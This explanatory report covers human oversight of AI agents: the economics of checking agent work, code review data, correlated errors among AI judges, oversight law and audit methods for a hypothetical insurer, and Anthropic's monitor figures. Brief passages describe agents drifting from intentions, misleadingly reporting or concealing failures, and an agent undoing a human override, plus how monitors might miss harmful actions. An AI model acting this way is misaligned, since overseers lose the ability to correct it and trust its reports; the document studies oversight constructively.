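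Employees who use AI in their own work also decide how much of its output to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this decision and finds that workers check too little when a mistake harms them less than it harms their employer. In the model, rewarding visible checks leads more workers to verify the AI's work, although the effect depends on their abilities. In practice, such a reward could also encourage people to mark work as checked without reading it.

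### The gap between automating and checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its core model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is

expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience.

The delay is a burden because somebody remains responsible until the result is known. A firm may discover a wrong refund within days, but it can take decades to discover that it underpriced a life insurance policy.

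Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to check it when the cost of checking is below their budget for that task. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. These figures, for 100 tasks, are invented:

| Computing power | Agents can do cheaply | People can afford to check | Both | Gap | Automated but unchecked |
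|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 40 | 50 | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| Doubled | 80 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gap is only a rough measure of the danger, because it is negative in the first row even though agents already do ten tasks that nobody can afford to check.

Firms have a reason to automate those tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks finished and passes the visible tests. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of agent work, the share that is unchecked, and how far the agents have drifted from what people want.

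Several of the paper's results follow from the mathematics. A firm's budget for checking limits how much automated work people can verify. The best budget rises with the firm's liability and the amount of work its agents do, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. Firms that bear only part of the harm their agents cause check too little. They also ignore the benefit to other firms, which can use the tools and knowledge that their checking produces.

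In their model, Catalini and colleagues choose the shapes of the cost curves and take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. They also assume that people get less practice as agents do more, that agents drift further from people's intentions as the gap widens, and that using AI to check AI makes this drift much worse.

In the model, therefore, the gap keeps widening only if automation gets cheaper faster than tools and training make checking cheaper. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarizes the argument by saying that biology fixes the time people need to check work, but in the model, better tools reduce the cost of checking.

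### What software teams do

Public software projects record who reviewed each code change, so they offer some of the best evidence on whether review is shrinking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular projects. Its counts imply that about 39% had a recorded review, and AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of those. People may have read changes without leaving a comment, so the records probably understate human review.

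The trend is less clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of projects with agent-written changes accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so by February 2026. A blog post by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing a 31% rise in changes accepted without review, though this evidence is weaker because it comes second-hand from a vendor. Both trends could be real if fewer teams skip review altogether but busy teams accept more changes without it.

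In the same data, the median time in review rose more than fivefold, which suggests that some teams skip reviews because they can't keep up. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on code written by people. A developer who has an agent write a change saves her own time, but a colleague on the same project may have to spend more time reviewing it.

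### Competing on speed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight will probably be at a serious disadvantage against those that hand more control to AI. The insurer's rule shows how this could happen. At a 1% error rate, a check is worth $7.20 and costs $6, so the insurer gains $1.20 by checking. But if the check delays payment, and the delay loses the insurer $2 of business per claim to a rival that pays instantly, the check costs $8. That is more than it is worth, so the insurer stops checking.

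If the rival reasons the same way, both stop checking. Neither gains customers from the other, and each is $1.20 a claim worse off than if both had kept checking. A rule requiring both to check would make them both better off, even before counting the benefit to claimants. In the 0.5% case, by contrast, an insurer would want to stop checking even if it had no rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. If AI does the work, institutions lose that second reason. People who earn less also have less to spend, and strikes lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

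Something similar could happen on a small scale at the insurer. A reviewer who sees hundreds of unfair rejections can refuse to approve them or threaten to resign, and an insurer that needs her has to take that seriously. Once the insurer stops checking rejections, she loses that power and may not know about the problem.

The larger argument is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. People would also have to lose influence over several institutions at once, since an insurer with no reviewers still needs customers and has to obey the courts. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This is plausible, though they don't measure how far it has happened.

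### Making firms bear the loss

If the insurer had to compensate everyone its errors harmed, its loss per error would rise from $1,200 to $3,600, and its decisions about checking would match society's interest. Partial compensation may be enough to make checking worthwhile for the insurer. At a 0.5% error rate, checking pays once an error costs the insurer more than $2,000, so it would have to bear only a little over $800 of the $2,400 that now falls on others. At a 0.3% error rate, it would have to bear almost all of the $2,400.

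Liability works only if somebody discovers the error. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) sets the fine at the damage divided by the chance of detection. If audits find one error in twenty, the fine for $2,400 of damage must be $48,000. A small firm may be unable to pay that, and any firm would have a strong reason to hide its errors.

The insurer could also respond to liability by improving its agents instead of employing reviewers. That would be good for claimants, but it wouldn't keep people ready to take over when the agents fail. *The Institutional Window* (2026) studies liability as a way to preserve that ability. In its model, people learn from the AI's failures, so a more reliable AI teaches them less. To keep their skill constant, the share of cases they must work themselves is

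fading rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + fading rate).

If the learning rate is ten times the fading rate, people must work half of all cases to keep their skills when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The share keeps rising as the AI fails less often, unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. Few firms would give up that much automation, so simulated cases are a more realistic way to keep people in practice.

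Liability insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. Suppose the insurer buys cover from another company for a flat premium, which reduces its own loss to $300 an error. Even at a 1% error rate, a check is then worth only $1.80 to the insurer, so it stops checking. A premium that rises with the audited error rate would restore the incentive. Catalini and colleagues predict, so far only from theory, that AI suppliers will sell guaranteed results and compete on their ability to pay for failures, which would give suppliers a reason to check. Catalini and colleagues also expect a few large firms to dominate the business.

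Reputation gives firms a reason to check AI work only if customers can recognize careful work. An insurance claimant, for example, rarely knows how another insurer would have decided her claim. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a firm that checks can't charge more, and cheaper rivals may drive it out of the market.

A regulator could stop rivals from undercutting one another by requiring a check on every claim. But at an error rate of 0.2%, each check would cost $6 and be worth only $4.32 to everyone combined. A limit on the error rate would not cap total harm, which also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the insurer's error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% while its settled claims tripled from 96,000 a day, daily errors would rise from 960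 to 1,440. Catalini and colleagues propose a fixed limit on the total risk from unchecked work. A firm could then expand only by improving its agents or checking more.

### Cheaper checks

Making checks cheaper is the most promising of these replies because the firm gains from it without a change in the law. If a better display of the evidence cuts the cost of a check from $6 to $3, checking is worth its cost again at the 0.5% error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that checking an agent's work should be cheaper than accepting it uncritically.

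Choosing which claims to check can save even more. Suppose a program flags a tenth of the settled claims, and these contain 60% of the errors. At an overall error rate of 0.5%, 3% of the flagged claims are wrong, so checking one is worth $21.60 to the insurer. Only 0.22% of the other claims are wrong, so checking one is worth $1.60 to the insurer and $4.80 to everyone, and both amounts are less than the check costs. The insurer would check only the flagged claims, which is also best for society. Wharton similarly recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people know where to look.

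The insurer still needs to check a random sample of the rest to confirm that the error rate has stayed at 0.22%. At $6 a check, a daily sample of 960 costs $5,760, compared with $576,000 for checking every settled claim.

### AI reviewers

The cheapest check may be a review by another AI. If an AI reviewer costs 5 cents a claim and catches 40% of errors, it is worth $2.40 a claim to the insurer at the 0.5% error rate, so the insurer should clearly use it. AI reviewers can also be better than people at some checks. For example, Anthropic's automatic checker was better than people at blocking dangerous commands.

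An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges tended to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They especially overrated models from the same provider.

Using several AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that leading models from different providers were more accurate than smaller ones but shared more of their errors. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, though not always the most accurate verdict. Using a different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)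 found shared errors there too.

These studies tested judges on tasks such as comparing two answers, so they don't show how often an AI reviewer would miss an insurance agent's mistakes. They support Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share blind spots with the agents they check, but they don't support any particular estimate of the damage.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 proposed software changes and found that projects accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Much of the AI reviewers' feedback was noise. But the AI reviews may not have caused the lower acceptance rate, because people may choose to review the more promising changes.

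Shared mistakes can make a harmful cut in human checking look justified. Suppose the insurer tests an AI reviewer on made-up errors, finds that it catches 90% of them, and concludes that only 0.05% of claims will still be wrong after the AI review. A human check would then be worth $1.08 to everyone, so stopping seems right. But if the reviewer catches only 40% of the agents' real errors, 0.3% of claims are still wrong. If people still catch 60% of those errors, a human check is worth $6.48 to everyone, more than it costs. The insurer should therefore test the AI reviewer on real mistakes that people have found in the agents' work before replacing people.

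## Testing whether human oversight is real

An insurer can pay enough people to check claims and still have nobody who can stop a bad decision. Many laws and company policies call for "meaningful human oversight", but an auditor can't test for it until someone defines the conditions it must meet.

### Conditions an auditor can check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and works out what an overseer needs to achieve it. She must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A "pseudo-option" only seems to give her that power, as when a stop button doesn't work or her workplace ignores what she decides. Control over her own actions includes being able to pay attention, so the job itself can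 make oversight ineffective if, for example, watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

This account assumes someone is already watching a system. An exception handler sees only the cases that agents escalate, so her oversight also depends on the right cases reaching her. The table adds that condition and divides the other conditions into things an insurer can measure.

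| Condition | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The right cases arrive | Random sample of settled claims | Agents settled claims that the rules reserve for people |
| Knowledge | Planted errors | Handlers miss errors that senior colleagues spot |
| Time | Minutes spent on each file, compared with its length | A 3,000-word file closed after one minute |
| Information | Which documents the handler can open | The agent's summary is her only source |
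| Independence | Pay, targets and managers' reactions | She must justify overrides but not approvals |
| Power | What happened after each override | The agent's decision went out anyway |

Oversight fails if any one of these is missing. For example, a skilled handler with plenty of time to read can't act on a claim that never reaches her.

A handler who is free to disagree with an agent still has no basis for doing so if everything she knows about the claim comes from that agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures. The handler therefore needs the surveyor's report as well as the agent's summary of it.

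Overseers' intentions are harder to measure than their time, so the table uses pay and targets instead. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with a conflicting interest from overseeing badly, but argues that overseers are more likely to have good intentions if their work is motivating.

### When oversight only moves the blame

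A rule that requires oversight can do harm if nobody checks these conditions. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest required meaningful human input. Green found that most research contradicted the policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions. The policies therefore gave a false sense of security. They made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the harm onto junior staff.

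Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. The agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a person in charge.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues call it mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. A handler who receives mostly doubtful claims is also more likely to help than one who checks everything. But Green's demand for evidence first makes sense for a private insurer too. The insurer could run the tests below during a trial, before it relies on its handlers as a safeguard.

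The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system beyond her control a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the company and the technology. For example, the handler who unknowingly approved a payment to a fraudster's bank account is the obvious person to discipline because her name is on the approval.

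Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she is morally responsible for the outcome and has the right intentions. Moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. If the handler couldn't have known about the bank details, she couldn't have overseen the payment effectively and doesn't deserve the blame for it.

People seem to sense when they are in this position. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt they had known less and had less to do with the crash than those who had a choice. An auditor could survey handlers anonymously about how often they feel unable to change a decision. She could also review the last ten mistakes for which the insurer disciplined a handler and check which of the six conditions held each time.

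### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. Under Article 26, firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

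These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The oversight duties did not change. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2028, when the Act takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, as planned.

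*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave the EU more time. That is enough time for a firm with high-risk systems to test its oversight and fix what fails.

The insurer in the example may not be covered, because Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the handling of burst-pipe claims. Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that an overseer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

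### Token involvement under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers many more systems. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A firm may still make them if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

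Under guidance that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, firms can't get around the word "solely" by adding a person who approves everything. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements closely match power, knowledge and information in the table.

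Courts have also discounted token human involvement. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that when a lender draws strongly on the score, producing it is itself an automated decision, even though the lender makes the final choice.

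The SCHUFA ruling matters to any insurer whose AI agents recommend decisions to human claims handlers. If handlers nearly always follow a recommendation to reject, a claimant could argue that the agent made the decision. The insurer would then need more than the handlers' signatures to show that they actually consider the claims.

### A Californian rule on health insurance

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, taking into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

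This is more specific than the European rules are about who must decide and what they must consider. But like those rules, it sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could try to comply by having a doctor sign a long list of denials.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had worked in roughly this way. Its PxDx software checked whether each claim was for a test or procedure that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

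Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

The reply is relevant to how much harm the denials did, although patients can still be left with the bill for treatment they have already had. It does not affect the test of oversight. All 300,000 denials together took about 100 hours of doctors' time, an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is enough to read five words at 250 words a minute.

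With an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, the doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the denials, or 6,000, even if they spent no time on the rest. At least 98% therefore got less than a minute. On these figures, the arrangement fails the condition on time, and the doctors can't have used whatever information was in the files.

The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A simple code-matching rule may be right nearly every time, and if so, the doctors' signatures did little harm, though they added nothing. To find out, Cigna or a regulator would have to draw a random sample of the denied claims and have other doctors decide them from the full records.

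### Sampling closed claims

An audit of the insurer should start the same way, with claims the agents have already settled. The auditor should not report to the manager who runs the agents. Experienced people decide each of the day's 960 randomly sampled claims before they see the agent's answer, and record whether the claim should have gone to a person.

Suppose they find five such missed exceptions. The estimate for the whole day is

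5 ÷ 960 × 96,000 = 500.

Chance could easily have made the count two or nine instead of five, so the 95% range is wide, from about 160 to 1,170 missed exceptions a day. If the insurer pools ten days of samples and finds 50 in 9,600 claims, the range narrows to about 370 to 660. A daily sample with no missed exceptions is only mildly reassuring, because even if the agents were missing 300 a day, one sample in twenty would contain none.

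The estimate also shows how well the escalation rules catch exceptions. If all 4,000 escalated claims needed a person, there were about 4,500 exceptions that day, and the rules escalated 89% of them. Given the estimate's range, that share could be from 77% to 96%.

Auditors also overlook some missed exceptions. If they recognize only 60% of the missed exceptions in the sample, finding five means the sample contains about eight, which scales to more than 800 a day. The insurer can estimate that percentage by planting known missed exceptions in the sample.

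### Planting known errors

The second step tests the people who decide escalated claims. Over a month, the insurer mixes 200 claims with wrong recommendations into the handlers' ordinary work. Reviewing these claims takes 40 hours of staff time, at 12 minutes each. If the handlers catch 120, their detection rate is 60%, with a range of about 53% to 67%. That is precise enough to judge the team, but not individual handlers.

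The planted claims should copy real mistakes from the first step, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. They should include wrong payments as well as wrong rejections, and the payment system has to block any payment a handler approves on them. The insurer also needs some claims whose recommendations are known to be right, because otherwise a handler who rejects every recommendation would get a perfect score.

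The insurer can also test whether the agents pass claims to people when they should. It can send the agents 100 test claims that its rules reserve for people, such as claims for fire damage above the £50,000 limit, and count how many reach a handler's screen.

### Recording time and overrides

The insurer's software should record how long each file was open, which documents the handler looked at and whether she changed the recommendation. The average time is not enough. If half of the claims take one minute each and the other half take 23, the average is the expected 12 minutes, even though half of the files went unread.

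Some claims are easy, so short review times are not always bad. The insurer should compare review times with how often handlers catch the planted errors. If handlers miss most of the errors in files they close within two minutes, they are closing those files too soon. A minimum time would be a poor remedy, because a tired handler can leave a file open without reading it. Records of which documents the handler opened are harder to fake, though not impossible.

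A low override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show by itself that the agents are good. If e is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that handlers catch and f the share of correct ones that they overturn, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Very different values of e, d and f can produce the same rate. These three invented teams each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them:

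| Team | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Correct ones overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with good agents | 20 | 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 2 |
| Approves nearly everything, with poor agents | 200 | 10% | 0% | 2% | 180 |
| Overrides at random, with good agents | 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 39 |

The second team leaves 90 times as many errors as the first, but a dashboard showing only the override rate would rank them equal. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from bad agents or from handlers who distrust the agents. To tell which, the insurer needs to estimate d and f from the planted claims, and e by having people decide a sample of escalated claims without seeing the recommendation.

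*Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software vendor Unless, draws a stronger conclusion from the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for its coding agent. The company argues that people who must approve each action learn to clear the queue, and it prefers limits that people set in advance and software enforces. That is good advice for dangerous commands, because people caught few of them in Anthropic's planted tests. It works less well for a claim with two conflicting clauses, because nobody can write down the answer beforehand.

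### Following overrides to the end

A handler may correctly reject a recommendation without changing the outcome for the claimant. To check for this, the auditor should pick 100 overrides at random and follow each one to the payment or letter the claimant received.

Suppose that 88 of the handler's 100 overrides took effect. In five of the other cases an agent reopened the file and restored its first decision, in four a manager reversed the handler's decision, and in three the claim got stuck between two computer systems. The five reopened files are pseudo-options, since the handler appeared to have a choice that the agent could undo. The manager's four reversals could be legitimate corrections of the handler's mistakes, but if he reviews only her overrides and never her approvals, she will learn to approve the agent's decisions.

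Speed counts as well. An override of a payment that went out an hour earlier is only a request to get the money back.

The results of the first four steps can be combined. If 89% of exceptions reach a person, handlers catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and 88% of their overrides take effect, then the insurer repairs

0.89 × 0.60 × 0.88 = 47%

of the errors that its handlers are there to repair, assuming that the agents are wrong equally often on the exceptions they pass up and those they miss. The lowest of the three figures is usually the best one to work on first. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% would bring the total to 63%, while making every override take effect would bring it only to 53%.

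### Rehearsing a stoppage

The last step is to stop the agents. Someone with the authority to halt them gives the order without warning the operations team, first for a small group of agents and later for all of them. The auditor records how long the last agent takes to stop, what the agents do with half-finished claims, and whether anything restarts by itself.

The insurer's agents settle 160 claims a minute over a ten-hour day. If the person on duty needs 15 minutes to find someone who is allowed to stop them, the agents settle another 2,400 claims.

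A rehearsal also shows whether the insurer could use its stop button in practice. About 10,000 claims arrive each hour, and 85 handlers can settle 425. A full stop would add more than 9,500 claims to the queue every hour, and a manager who knows this will hesitate to order one even when the agents are clearly making mistakes. Stopping only one type of claim is more realistic, but stopping a type that makes up 5% of the total still holds back 500 claims an hour. The insurer should decide in advance what happens to those claims. For example, it might make small emergency payments to families who can't live at home and leave the other claims until the next day.

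### How Anthropic reports on its own agents

Few companies publish figures on how they oversee their agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for AI companies and gave the company's own results. One concerns how well Anthropic can oversee agents on its systems and intervene in what they do. It covers the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks, how quickly reviews happen and how often something is escalated.

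In August 2026, automatic monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the post. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, while about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone.

So machines do nearly all of the checking. If all 50 cases came from that platform, people would review one case a week for every 600 agents running there. People could not realistically read everything, given the reading times Wilmers and colleagues calculated.

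The share of blocked actions that people review depends on how many actions the agents take. If each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute around the clock, they would take about 300 million a week, and the monitors would block about 6,000. People would see fewer than one in 100 of those blocked actions. If each agent took one action an hour, the monitors would block about 100 a week, and people could look at half of them. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the weekly number of actions.

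Full coverage is an achievement, because monitors can't catch an action they don't see. But coverage measures only how much the monitors look at, and a monitor that approved everything would also have 100% coverage. The low blocking rate is ambiguous in the same way as the insurer's low override rate, because it could mean that the agents seldom do anything wrong or that the monitors seldom detect it when they do.

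According to Park, outsiders could verify the oversight figures only if Anthropic also published how many known malfunctions its monitors detect, which is the equivalent of planting errors, and let independent testers try to get harmful actions past the monitors. For the 50 cases that reach people, the other steps of the insurer's audit would also be useful, such as measuring how long each review takes and checking whether it changes what the agent does.

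In the same post, Anthropic said it would give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could check safety practices and monitor figures like these. In October it announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.
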